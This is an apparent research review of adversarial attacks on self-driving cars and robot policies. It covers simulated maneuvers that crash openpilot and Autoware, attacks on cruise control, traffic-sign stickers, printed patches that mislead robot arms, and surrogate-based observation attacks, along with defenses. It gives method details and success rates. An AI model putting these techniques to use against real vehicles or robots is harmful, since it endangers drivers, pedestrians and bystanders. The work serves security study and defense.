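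For example, suppose that a needless hard stop costs the self-driving car 1 unit and a collision costs 1,000. Among ordinary drivers who creep toward the lane line in a certain way, 5% go on to cut in, and the self-driving car will hit them unless it brakes. The expected costs are

- if it keeps its speed: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- if it brakes: 1

The best policy is to brake when a car creeps toward the line, so an attacker who creeps and never merges can make the autonomous car brake every time. A policy that ignored creeping cars would defeat this attacker, but it would do 50 times worse with everybody else. Ignoring them would be better only if attackers made up more than 98% of the drivers who creep like this. As long as the autonomous car can't tell the attacker from an ordinary driver, the attack succeeds without revealing any defect in the policy.

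Demontis and colleagues give the example of cars that must yield to an ambulance while still trying to reach their own destinations. Any car that correctly yields to a real ambulance will also yield to a convincing fake one.

Behavior designed to accommodate other road users can still be plainly defective. The school bus fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, so the car drove on when it should have stayed stopped.

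One way to tell whether an attack has found a defect in a policy is to ask whether a different policy would have resisted it without driving worse in ordinary traffic. A careful human driver is a useful comparison. Song and colleagues describe an attack on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in which the car ahead brakes, then speeds up and turns right. It blocks the victim's view of a curve for about a second, and the victim drives straight into a concrete wall. They argue that a human driver would have slowed down while the view was blocked and remembered the curve, whereas openpilot uses only a limited number of past camera frames. Remembering the curve would have prevented this crash and should not make ordinary driving worse, so this attack found a defect.

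## When can an attacker run a copy of a robot or driving system?

An attacker who has a copy of a car's software and a simulator to run it in avoids most of the obstacles to practicing on a real car. The merging driver could restart a failed merge at once, crash without consequences and keep using the old version after the real car is updated. But the attack may still fail on the real car, either because its software differs from the copy or because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world.

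An attacker might get a copy of a robot or driving system by downloading open-source driving software or the weights of a published model, buying the machine, or using the simulator in which the victim's developers trained the system.

### Open-source driving software

Two complete driving systems are free to download. openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises, and Autoware aims to drive without human help in certain places. Song and colleagues searched for harmful maneuvers against both in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their attacker measures the victim's speed and position and knows which control software the victim runs.

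Their search program, Acero, gives the victim a safety score at every step. For most kinds of collision, the score is

ρ = TTC − τ

where TTC, the time to collision, is the number of seconds until the victim hits something if nobody changes speed, and τ is roughly the time the victim needs to stop. If the victim is 20 meters from an obstacle and closing at 5 meters per second, TTC is 4 seconds. If it needs 3 seconds to stop, the score is 1. Acero counts a score below zero as a violation.

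At each step, Acero tries a range of throttle, brake and steering commands for the attacker's car, rewinds the scene after each one, and keeps the command that lowers the score most. An attacker can use the score to tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding, while the merging driver on a real road learns only whether the other car braked. To rewind, Acero restarts the scene and replays every earlier command, because going back a single step left later camera frames in the driving software's memory and caused errors.

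The score depends only on where the cars are and how fast they move. Song and colleagues could have read the networks' weights, but their search needed only action sampling and unlimited resets. They also ran each driving system as a whole, so they avoided the mistake of attacking a network whose output a controller or safety rule then overrides.

The 7,000 tests produced 341 successful attacks. In 73.3% of these, the victim hit another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fixed object. Grouping attacks with similar paths left 28 distinct kinds.

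| | openpilot | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Successful attacks | 219 (11.0%) | 122 (2.4%) |
| Kinds of attack | 13 | 15 |
| Kinds caused by a blocked view | 7 | 6 |
| Kinds caused by a perception error | 6 | 4 |
| Kinds caused by a planning error | 0 | 5 |
| Weather conditions in which a replay worked (average) | 36.8% | 22.9% |
| Replays that worked despite small driving errors (average) | 25.4% | 26.7% |

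The two systems faced different tests, so the success rates don't show that Autoware is safer. In the tests most like the merging example, the attacker's car cut in near the car running Autoware on a highway. There were 42 violations in 500 tests on an otherwise empty road, and 15 in 500 with other traffic and varied weather.

An average test took about four minutes for openpilot and nine for Autoware. At that rate, all 7,000 tests would take about 37 days on one desktop computer, or 12 days on the three that Song and colleagues used. Either is much less than the 150 days of continuous driving estimated above for one adversary on the road, and the tests don't risk injuring anyone.

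### Would these attacks work on a real road?

Song and colleagues did not test any of the attacks on real cars. The last two rows of the table give the best evidence of how they would fare. The attack worked in only about a third of weather conditions for openpilot and under a quarter for Autoware. When each command had a random error of up to 5%, about three quarters of replays failed. If weather and driving errors acted independently, a replay against openpilot would work about 9% of the time. Song and colleagues conclude that a human driver could still carry out the attacks, which is true if the driver can keep trying, but few people could reproduce a recorded sequence of pedal and wheel positions to within 5%.

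These replays probably understate what a better attacker could do. Acero produces a fixed list of commands, so an early error leaves the cars out of position for the commands that follow. An adversarial policy would adjust its commands to the cars' actual positions.

The simulator also lacked automatic emergency braking, a separate system in many cars that brakes when a crash is imminent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this braking might have prevented some of the collisions, though it is less reliable for side impacts and for pedestrians at night.

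How well an attack found in simulation works on a real road should depend on what caused the crash. One Autoware crash happened because a setting in the planning code defaulted to zero, which made the software skip a step for slowing down. Changing the setting to 3 prevented the crash. A real car with the same default would have the same fault, however realistic the simulator's graphics are. In contrast, one openpilot crash occurred only when sunlight reflected off a wet road into the camera and the attacker's car cut into the glare. We can expect that attack to work on a real road only if CARLA renders wet asphalt accurately.

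The copy also has to match the victim's system. Song and colleagues found no path that caused a crash in both systems, although similar weaknesses caused crashes in each. They tested openpilot 0.8.6, which is now several versions old. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that, even without an attack, openpilot still hit the car ahead in one simulated scenario where that car braked abruptly on a curve. New versions may therefore keep some general weaknesses even if an exact sequence of commands stops working.

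Open-source software also lets anyone with a suitable car test attacks in the real world. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used a Kia Soul EV running Autoware to confirm that mirrors could disrupt its lidar and lead to unsafe driving. This was an observation attack, but researchers could use the same car to test Acero's maneuvers on a closed track.

### Making other cars crash with cruise control

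Adaptive cruise control is a much simpler victim. It keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and many ordinary cars have it. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, simulated four cars in single file on a straight highway in CARLA. The attacker drives the first car and wants two of the cars behind to collide with each other without being hit itself. Once a follower is close to the car ahead, it sets its acceleration by the rule

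a = K₁ · (gap − d) + K₂ · (v_ahead − v)

where d is the desired gap, v is the follower's speed, v_ahead is the speed of the car ahead, and K₁ and K₂ determine how strongly the follower reacts. It slows down if the gap is too small or the car ahead is slower.

Every six seconds, the attacker chooses how hard to accelerate or brake, and the program fills in smooth changes between those points. A search algorithm proposes a sequence, simulates and scores it, then uses the score to choose the next one. It had 100 attempts for each combination of gap and speed. The better of two algorithms found 1,840 successful attacks when the cars began at cruising speed and 1,594 when they began at rest. These counts do not measure how often any one attack would work, because the algorithm keeps trying variations on sequences that have already succeeded.

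The attacker often sped up, let the others accelerate to close the gap, and then braked hard. The requirement to stay safe made a large difference. In earlier tests with a fixed braking pattern, the car behind hit the attacker in all 300 attempts at gaps of 2 to 4 meters. In the newer tests, attacks succeeded most often at gaps of 7 to 9 meters and least often at 11 meters or more.

All of these gaps are very short for a highway. The longest that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested was 15 meters, which a car covers in 0.75 seconds at their lowest target speed of 20 meters per second (72 km/h). At that speed, the two-second gap that driving instructors often recommend would be 40 meters. The researchers also wrote the controller themselves, so their results show a weakness in a simple control rule when cars are packed tightly together, but cruise controls on sale may not share it.

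Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues give a good reason why such attacks would matter if they worked. Human drivers react unpredictably, so an attacker who brakes hard in front of one may well be hit. An attacker who has tested the maneuver on the victim's software can be more confident of not being hit, and can repeat it against every car that runs the same software.

### A shared training simulator

Engineers train many robot policies in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and then copy them to the robot with their weights fixed. An attacker who can use the same simulator and run the same policy can train an adversary there too.

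In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a simulation-trained attack on real robots, in what they call the first real-world evaluation of an adversarial policy. They used ten e-puck2s, small wheeled robots that start scattered around an indoor arena and have to gather in one place. After training the robots in simulation, they gave the attacker control of one robot and trained its policy to keep the group apart, while the other nine policies stayed frozen. They then froze the attacker's policy too and moved all ten policies to the real robots.

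During training, the attacker receives the full state of the simulation and a reward based on the distances between the robots, but not the victims' weights or rewards. In the real arena, it has only its own robot's observations. This is action sampling, and the attacker does all of it before meeting the real victims.

The adversary's total reward is

r_total = r + λ · I

where r is the reward for keeping the robots apart, I measures the adversary's influence on the victims, and λ sets how much influence counts. One network learns to predict each victim's next action, since the attacker can't read the victims' policies. Another learns which actions by the victims would do the most harm to the group. I is higher when the predicted actions are closer to the harmful ones.

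If the adversary were rewarded for how well its actions predicted the victims' actions, it could earn the reward by following the victims rather than influencing them. Li and colleagues prevent this by averaging the predictions over all the actions the adversary might have taken.

Li and colleagues tested this method and four others ten times each on the real robots. Its average score was 5.43 points above the next best method's, and its advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. The score alone is hard to interpret, because an adversary can increase the distances simply by driving away. In the photographed outcomes, the adversaries trained with other methods drove away, and the victims gathered as usual. Only the new method produced an adversary that lured a victim away from the group.

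The attack therefore also worked on real robots, but its visible effect was modest, since the other eight victims still gathered. Li and colleagues had also trained the victims themselves, so they had the exact policies and simulator, an advantage most attackers would lack.

### Making a walking robot fall

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the same attack in simulation and on a real robot more precisely. The attack targeted a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. This controller had been part of the winning entry in a DARPA competition held in underground environments. The adversary changes the robot's speed and turning commands and adds small errors to its estimate of which way up it is.

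They trained the adversary in simulation and then ran it on the real robot. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance in both settings, although they stopped the real test just before the robot hit the ground. With errors limited to 2°, it stayed up in both. So the simulation predicted both the weakness and roughly how large an error would trigger it. The robot's normal estimation errors reached almost 3° even on flat indoor ground, so such a fall could conceivably happen without an attacker.

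This is strong evidence that simulation can reveal real weaknesses in a walking controller, but it is weaker evidence about adversarial policies, because the attacker would have to break into the robot to change its commands and sensor estimates. Shi and colleagues also trained adversaries that push the robot, which is closer to what another machine or person could do. They tested these adversaries only in simulation because they couldn't reproduce the exact forces on the real robot.

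Their other experiments suggest that a copy is much more useful to an attacker who can train against it automatically. They used a simpler controller and pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests with constant, random or sudden pushes never made the simulated robot fall in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary made it fall every time. They then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make it fall using joysticks, which could push the robot and change its commands. Only three succeeded, and the fastest averaged 4 seconds per fall. A trained adversary with similar limits took 1.38 seconds.

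Developers can use the same copy to fix the problem. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller with the adversary present 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed to topple it even with errors of up to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) similarly found that a robot arm kept the robustness it had gained against a simulated adversary.

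These results probably carried over partly because the developers had already worked to narrow the sim-to-real gap. They needed simulations accurate enough for the robots to gather or walk in the real world, and that accuracy also helps an attacker. The type of input also matters, because a walking controller relies heavily on quantities such as joint angles, which are easier to simulate than camera images.

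Attacks that rely on simple geometry also transfer well from simulation to real robots. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), boxes placed to obstruct a real robot arm had much the same effect as in simulation. Attacks on camera-based policies have to survive changes in lighting and print quality, but *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that its crafted objects lost only a little of their effect. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a real robot's smoothed movements can partly compensate for a bad decision by its policy.

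### Buying the machine

The maker of a commercial car may keep its code and simulator secret, but an attacker with enough money can buy the car, practice attacks on it in private, and choose when each attempt starts.

Running a copy of a system may give an attacker little access to its workings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case, in which engineers at the automotive supplier Harman used a method they called "TV in the loop" to attack the speed-sign reader in a production car. They wanted to print altered speed signs that the car would misread, but they could see only the reader's final answer, which they recorded from the car's internal network. The reader also worked only while the car was moving, so they had to drive past a sign each time they tested it.

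They therefore did most of the work without the car:

1. They trained their own sign classifiers on photographs of German speed signs and used the weights to design about 1,500 altered signs.
2. They displayed the signs on a television, photographed them from various angles and distances, and gave the photographs to a different classifier of their own.
3. They kept about 100 signs that had fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the usable views, and narrowed them down by hand.
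4. They printed the remaining signs at full size and drove the car past them on a test track.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car read the false speed they had chosen or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected.

The 40% figure is for signs that had already passed a demanding selection. Before the tests, Morgulis and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer. Despite the method's name, the loop with the television never included the car's own sign reader. Buying the car let them check the attack, but they had to find it using stand-ins for that reader.

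An owner with more technical skill may get further by reverse-engineering the car. Morgulis and colleagues describe how, in the same year, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reverse-engineered a Tesla to look for security flaws. The lab triggered the automatic wipers with patterns on a screen in front of the car, and found that stickers on the road could make the car detect a lane that wasn't there. If reverse engineering recovers the network, the attacker can query it without driving the car.

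Since then, researchers have repeatedly tested attacks on commercial robots, including the arm surrounded by boxes, and found that many attacks discovered in simulation keep much of their effect on real hardware. But they usually chose and installed the policy themselves, so their results are better evidence about the sim-to-real gap than about what a customer could learn from a manufacturer's closed software.

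For the merging driver, a private track would remove other traffic and shorten the resets. If a merge took 10 seconds and setting up the next one took 30, the 100,000 merges estimated above would still take 46 days of continuous driving. An attack that needed only 4,000 encounters would take about 44 hours. The owner might also be able to decline software updates on the practice car, but other people's cars could still change. This approach would help little against robotaxis, which people can usually ride in but not buy.

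### Downloading the weights

An attacker who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, which is more than any of the attacks on copies described above required. As with KataGo, the attacker can also keep the copy frozen and run it on any input.

Many open models are available for robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs the robot's movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that developers still widely use π0.5, whose weights came out in September 2025, and names GR00T and MolmoAct2 as alternatives. Other open models include OpenVLA, with 7 billion weights, and Octo, with 93 million, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), printed patches designed to mislead several robot policies disrupted a real robot's work.

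It is unclear whether any robots on sale run the original π0.5 weights unchanged. Developers mostly use π0.5 as a starting point and continue training it for their own robots and tasks, which changes the weights. In that case, an attacker who downloads the original has white-box access only to the model from which the victim's model was trained.

The same problem arises with the most prominent open models for cars. NVIDIA (2026) announced its Alpamayo family in January. It named JLR (the maker of Jaguar and Land Rover cars), Lucid and Uber among the companies that could use the family to develop self-driving vehicles. The models take video from a car's cameras and output a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page for the family, users had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times by August. The smaller ones run on a single graphics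 processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

NVIDIA also provides AlpaSim, an open-source closed-loop simulator, and AlpaGym, a program for reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, where traffic reacts to the car. These tools are meant for improving the driving model, but an attacker could probably adapt them to train another car against it. The merging driver would then have a modern driving policy, a simulator and unlimited resets, and would only have to pay for a computer.

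However, NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centers rather than in cars, although the paper on the first model reports successful road tests in a real vehicle. Developers use the teachers to train smaller "student" models, a process called distillation, and put the students in vehicles. In August, NVIDIA opened the largest model to commercial use and applied the same license to the whole family, so companies may now build products from any of them. Converge Digest's *nvidia aligns open reasoning models and drive hyperion* reports that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, but this doesn't mean the car runs the published Alpamayo weights.

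A student model is trained to imitate its teacher, so it may share some of the teacher's weaknesses. But the student is a smaller network, and the carmaker may train it on different data and add its own safety rules. An attack that works on the teacher may therefore not transfer to the student.

openpilot is the clearest case of a driving product whose users run a model that anyone can download. *openpilot 0.11*, its developers' account of a recent version, describes a new driving model trained with a learned simulator. It also reports that people using the development version now prefer a mode in which the neural network controls the car's speed, rather than a separate cruise-control policy. In that mode, what the network outputs should be a better guide to what the car does, which makes querying a downloaded copy more informative. An attacker who had the same version as the victim would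 no longer have to guess at its software. They would still have to deal with the sim-to-real gap, and with a human driver who can take over.

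## What can an attacker do with few queries or none?

People can download openpilot's driving model, but not the software of a robotaxi or of most cars on sale. An attacker who can't copy such a system or practice on it for months has three ways to manage with less information:

- **Transfer:** develop the attack on a similar system and hope that it also works on the victim.
- **Imitation:** use recordings of the victim, or of another system doing the same task, to build a surrogate.
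- **Efficient search:** query the victim, but in a way that takes fewer queries.

An attacker with few queries or none can compute an attack on a surrogate, but the attack still has to transfer to the victim. Most of the research concerns observation attacks. For adversarial policies, the clearest evidence on transfer comes from Go, where the cyclic adversary rarely beat programs it had never trained against.

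### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Researchers have designed stickers that stop an image recognition model from detecting a traffic sign. Without querying a car, an attacker can design such a sticker against a public model, put it on a real sign and hope that the car's unknown recognition model misses the sign too.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They used two public detectors to design stickers for each of three published attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize 25 mph speed limit signs (one car did both), which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tried each combination three times, driving toward the sign at 5 mph on an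 empty rooftop parking lot.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked all three times.

| Attack | Transfer success reported in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Success rates on academic models did not predict results on these cars. FTE had the best earlier results, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every test here. RP2 had the worst earlier results, yet one of its stickers reliably hid a stop sign. The two attacks that succeeded did so against the same car, and neither could hide a speed limit sign from it.

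The overall success rate of 6.67% comes from a few stickers that worked reliably on one function of one car. The rest apparently didn't work at all. An attacker can't tell in advance which sticker will work, but can find out by renting the car and driving past the sign a few times. Transfer therefore replaces most of the access that an attack would otherwise need, but a little direct testing still makes a great difference.

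With only three runs per combination, the study may have missed some moderately successful combinations. An attack that worked a third of the time would fail all three runs about 30% of the time. There can't be many of these, though. The 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, which would have only about a 1% chance if the attacks worked even 5% of the time on average.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A sticker can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car might detect the sign.

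Suppose that a car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and that the sticker hides the sign with probability q each time. The chance that the car never detects the sign is

qⁿ

With q at 0.9 and ten chances, this is only about 35%. Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, because the attack has to work only once. If it works with probability q each time, its overall chance of success is

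1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1 and ten chances, this is about 65%. Consecutive frames from a real camera are similar, so the chances aren't independent and the true effect is smaller, though it can still be large. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

Memory can't explain all the failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and both successes were against a car that had it. The slow test speed may have contributed to the failures. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the stickers had to keep working for much longer than they would on a street. On the other hand, all the tests took place on sunny afternoons, and changing light might make the stickers less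 reliable.

The study estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because it counts all sales by five brands, while the tests covered only one model from each of four brands. The results are compatible with the 40% success rate that Morgulis and colleagues achieved, because they attacked only one car and used signs they had already screened.

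### Patches and objects that fool several robot policies

Attacks have transferred much better between robot policies, although most of the evidence comes from simulation. *One Patch, Many Policies* used the weights of FastWAM, a policy for robot arms, to design a printed pattern, then tested it on four other policies without using any information about them. The pattern is a 25-centimeter square that the attacker places under an object the robot has to handle.

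The attack compares FastWAM's internal activations with and without the patch, just before the network outputs its actions, and adjusts the patch's colors to make the difference as large as possible. It doesn't aim for a particular wrong movement, which might disrupt one task but not another, so the same patch can disrupt many tasks.

The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks that each policy completed, with 400 attempts per policy in each condition. The last column uses whichever of two versions of the patch worked better on average, and the other version gave similar results.

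| Policy | No patch | Patch with a random pattern | Patch designed on FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

The random pattern is a control, needed because any unfamiliar object in view might confuse a robot. It accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the damage to the four policies that the attacker hadn't studied. The rest is due to the attacker's design.

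Placement also mattered. When the patch lay at a fixed spot on the table instead of under an object, the policies still completed between 50% and 91% of their tasks. In tasks with two objects to move, the attacker could choose which one to disrupt. With the patch under the second object, the five policies completed 7 of 300 tasks, but in about 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The attacker needs no access to the robot's software, but must get a fairly large patch under the right object.

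*One Patch, Many Policies* reports that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but its main text gives no success rates for that test. *Beyond the Patch* gives physical results. Its attack targets robots with a wrist camera, which see an object from constantly changing angles. A flat patch looks small and distorted from the side, so the attack puts the pattern on a solid object. In simulation, a robot meant to reach for a soup can went to a patterned mustard bottle instead in 79% of trials. The rate was 57% to 71% when the policy used a different image network from the one the attacker had studied.

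The physical tests used a Fetch robot, with 30 trials for each of four combinations of object and scene. The robot went to the attacker's object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. The drop ranged from 3 to 23 percentage points, though the paper calls it slight.

These trials measured how well the attack transferred from simulation to a real robot. The tests of transfer to an unfamiliar policy, which used different image networks, took place only in simulation. An attacker who knows nothing about a real robot's policy needs both kinds of transfer to work at once.

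This may help explain why the robot attacks look much more successful than the sign attacks. All the policies in *One Patch, Many Policies* performed the same benchmark tasks in the same simulator. The commercial cars differed from the attackers' models in many ways, and had features, such as memory, that the attackers hadn't known about.

### Surrogates

An attacker can build a surrogate without any information from the victim by training another policy for the same task. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attacker who can't inspect the victim but can train a policy in the victim's environment and compute the attack on that policy. This works only if policies that learned the same task share some weaknesses. A surrogate trained on recordings of the victim should match it more closely.

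Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, used recordings to imitate whole teams of agents in simulated battles, football matches and navigation tasks. Their method, AdapAM, trains a stand-in for each team member on pairs of observations and actions. It also trains a second network to distinguish the stand-in's actions from the real agent's, and trains the stand-in to make its actions harder to distinguish.

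The attacker can read the stand-ins' weights, so it can calculate a small change to an observation that would make one take a chosen harmful action. It then makes the same change to the real agent's observation. Another policy chooses which agent to attack and which action to cause at each timestep. When the attack ran at every timestep, the victims' win rate fell from 100% to zero in four of the six environments that have winners and losers. In the other two, which had larger teams, it fell to 22% and 28%.

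Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, and imitation does let the attacker work without the victims' weights. But the attacker still needs a lot of contact with the victims, because the policy that chooses whom to deceive learns by repeatedly attacking the real team. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward.

They also consider it impractical for an attacker to control an agent's actions, as the attacker does in the work of Gleave and colleagues, and instead assume that the attacker can alter what an agent observes. In road traffic, however, controlling an agent is more practical, because driving in the next lane is much easier than rewriting another car's sensor data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a patch on an agent's camera could alter its observations, but in their experiments they changed the observations directly.

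### An attack learned from recordings of safe behavior

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, went further and prepared their attack without querying the victim. Their victims were policies trained to earn a reward while keeping safety violations, such as speeding, below a limit. In simulation, the attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior for each victim and an environment with the same task, in which it could train its own policy. It did not know the safety rules.

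The attacker builds three models:

1. A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action.
2. A danger score c is trained to output −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for observations that the attacker's own policy reaches.
3. A surrogate policy π learns to earn the task's reward while keeping the danger score low.

The attacker first lets the surrogate explore the environment, then trains the score to distinguish the surrogate's behavior from the recordings, and then trains the surrogate to avoid whatever the score has marked as dangerous.

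During the attack, the attacker reads the victim's observation o at each timestep and looks for the change δ that maximizes

c( f( o, π(o + δ) ) )

where δ can alter each number in the observation by at most a fixed amount. The innermost part is the action that the surrogate would take if it received the false observation. The dynamics model predicts where that action would lead from the true observation, and the danger score rates the result. The attacker improves δ in 25 small steps using only its own models, and then gives o + δ to the victim.

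Fan and colleagues tested this attack on five simulated tasks at three strengths each. It caused more violations than random changes of the same size in 12 of the 15 cases. In 7 of those 12, it also did better than attacks that used the victim's own estimates of future reward and safety cost.

In the simulated driving task, the attack took the victim from almost never speeding to speeding for about 12 timesteps per episode. The victim's reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so a developer who monitored the reward alone might have missed the attack.

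Recordings of a different policy trained for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the violations caused with the two sources. A company may therefore gain little protection from keeping its robot's recordings secret if somebody else has published recordings of a similar robot doing the same job.

### What happened on a real robot?

Fan and colleagues also attacked a ROSMASTER R2, a small mobile robot, as it drove around an indoor track. They again built the attacker's models from recorded trajectories. Each run lasted up to 300 timesteps.

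| Condition | Segments that ended off the track |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0 of 20 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0 of 5 |
| Two simpler attacks through the same surrogate | 10 of 25 |
| The new attack | 17 of 19 |
| The new attack with the victim's gradients | 5 of 5 |

The robot could tolerate random changes of this size, so the attack worked because of how the attacker chose the changes. White-box access to the victim made little difference to the number of exits, although five segments are too few to measure the difference well.

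This is strong evidence that an attacker can make a real robot fail without querying it first, but the attack requires an unusual degree of control over the robot. The robot's software compresses each camera image into 128 numbers and adds the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker reads and rewrites these 130 numbers at every timestep. Fan and colleagues describe this as a compromised perception pipeline. They did not try to fool the camera from outside.

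An attacker who had broken that far into a robot might be able to copy its weights or take over its steering, and would then need a surrogate less. The recordings also contain the robot's internal observations and commands, which a bystander couldn't collect with a video camera. The driver of the merging car doesn't have the recordings and can't change what the self-driving car senses.

### Can developers defend against it?

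Fan and colleagues tested defenses on three of the simulated tasks. Training a policy against random noise or other attacks gave inconsistent protection. This training reduced average violations per episode from 96.8 to between 65 and 72 in a task where a car had to drive in circles without crossing a boundary, but in a drone task, violations rose from 65.6 to between 108 and 259.

A different kind of training worked better. It penalized the policy whenever a small change to an observation had a large effect on its choice of action. The best version cut violations to 0.8 in the car task and to zero in the drone task. But it also lowered the drone's reward without any attack, from 1,137 for the undefended policy to 553.

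In a fourth task, policies that drove more slowly had no violations at the two lower attack strengths and far fewer than the undefended policy at the highest, but they lost 7% to 15% of their reward. Slower driving is a simple defense that doesn't require knowing how the attacker will choose the false observations.

The owner of the recordings could also corrupt them before release. Fan and colleagues tried this by adding noise and mixing in episodes of random behavior. In one task, this weakened the attack in nearly every case, but it also made the recordings much less useful for legitimate imitation learning. In the drone task described above, corrupted recordings often made the attack stronger, in some cases by a factor of 25.

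### Making each query count

An attacker who can query the victim can use a better search to reduce the number of queries. *SEBA*, which attacks policies that act on images, reduces queries in two ways.

The first is during the attack itself. Two common methods that search for a new alteration at every timestep needed 202 and 400 queries per step. For a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, the 400-query method would have to run the victim's network 8,000 times a second. *SEBA* trains a network in advance to produce the alterations, so it needs no extra queries once the attack begins.

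An attacker can also train with fewer queries. On simulated walking, running and reaching tasks, *SEBA* used 800,000 queries to the victim and 160,000 timesteps in the environment, while two rival methods that also train an attacker in advance used about 4 million of each. *SEBA* still made the victims fail almost completely in most tasks. For example, it cut a simulated running robot's score from 859 to 1.6.

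The world model reduces the number of environment timesteps the attack needs, but not the number of victim queries. Without it, the attack needed 800,000 timesteps. On a real robot running at 20 timesteps a second, 160,000 timesteps would take a little over two hours and 4 million would take more than two days, which would be a practical difference for someone with a robot in a workshop.

*SEBA* reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, but each query still requires feeding altered images to the victim's network and seeing the reward that follows. It would not help the merging driver, who lacks that access. All of these results come from simulation.

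### What the public learns about robotaxis

Drivers and pedestrians can study a robotaxi by meeting it in traffic, without a surrogate or technical skill. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when the Waymo car has the right of way because, she says, "I know that automatic car is gonna stop".

Public warnings suggest that others have considered such behavior too. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* asks drivers not to cut off or tailgate driverless cars, and warns that a car may stop if its sensors detect something odd. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) warns people not to jump in front of Tesla's Cybercab. Neither source measures how often people try to exploit robotaxis or how often they succeed.

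An attacker can learn what a car usually does from a few encounters. If the car has stopped all ten times that someone cut in front of it, the attacker can be 95% confident that it stops at least 74% of the time when cut off. After 30 stops out of 30, that figure rises to about 90%. Estimating any probability to within 0.05 takes far more encounters, 738. But a few dozen may not be enough to act on safely, because a driver who pulls out in front of a car that fails to stop one time in ten will soon have a crash. The attacker also learns almost nothing about rare failures from so few encounters.

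The six questions about access make it clearer what the public gets:

| Question | What public experience provides |
|---|---|
| What comes back? | Visible actions, such as stopping or yielding |
| In which situations? | Only those that arise in traffic |
| How many times? | Perhaps dozens for one person, and a huge number for the public as a whole |
| Reset and repeat? | No, although similar situations recur at the same junctions |
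| Sees what the victim sees? | No |
| Frozen victim? | Only between updates |

The number of encounters is the most favorable of these for an attacker. According to the City of San Antonio, Waymo has reported 127 million miles of driving. But most of the people who encountered its cars kept no records and didn't share what they saw. A group that pooled its dashcam videos could learn much more than one driver could, but it still couldn't repeat a situation exactly.

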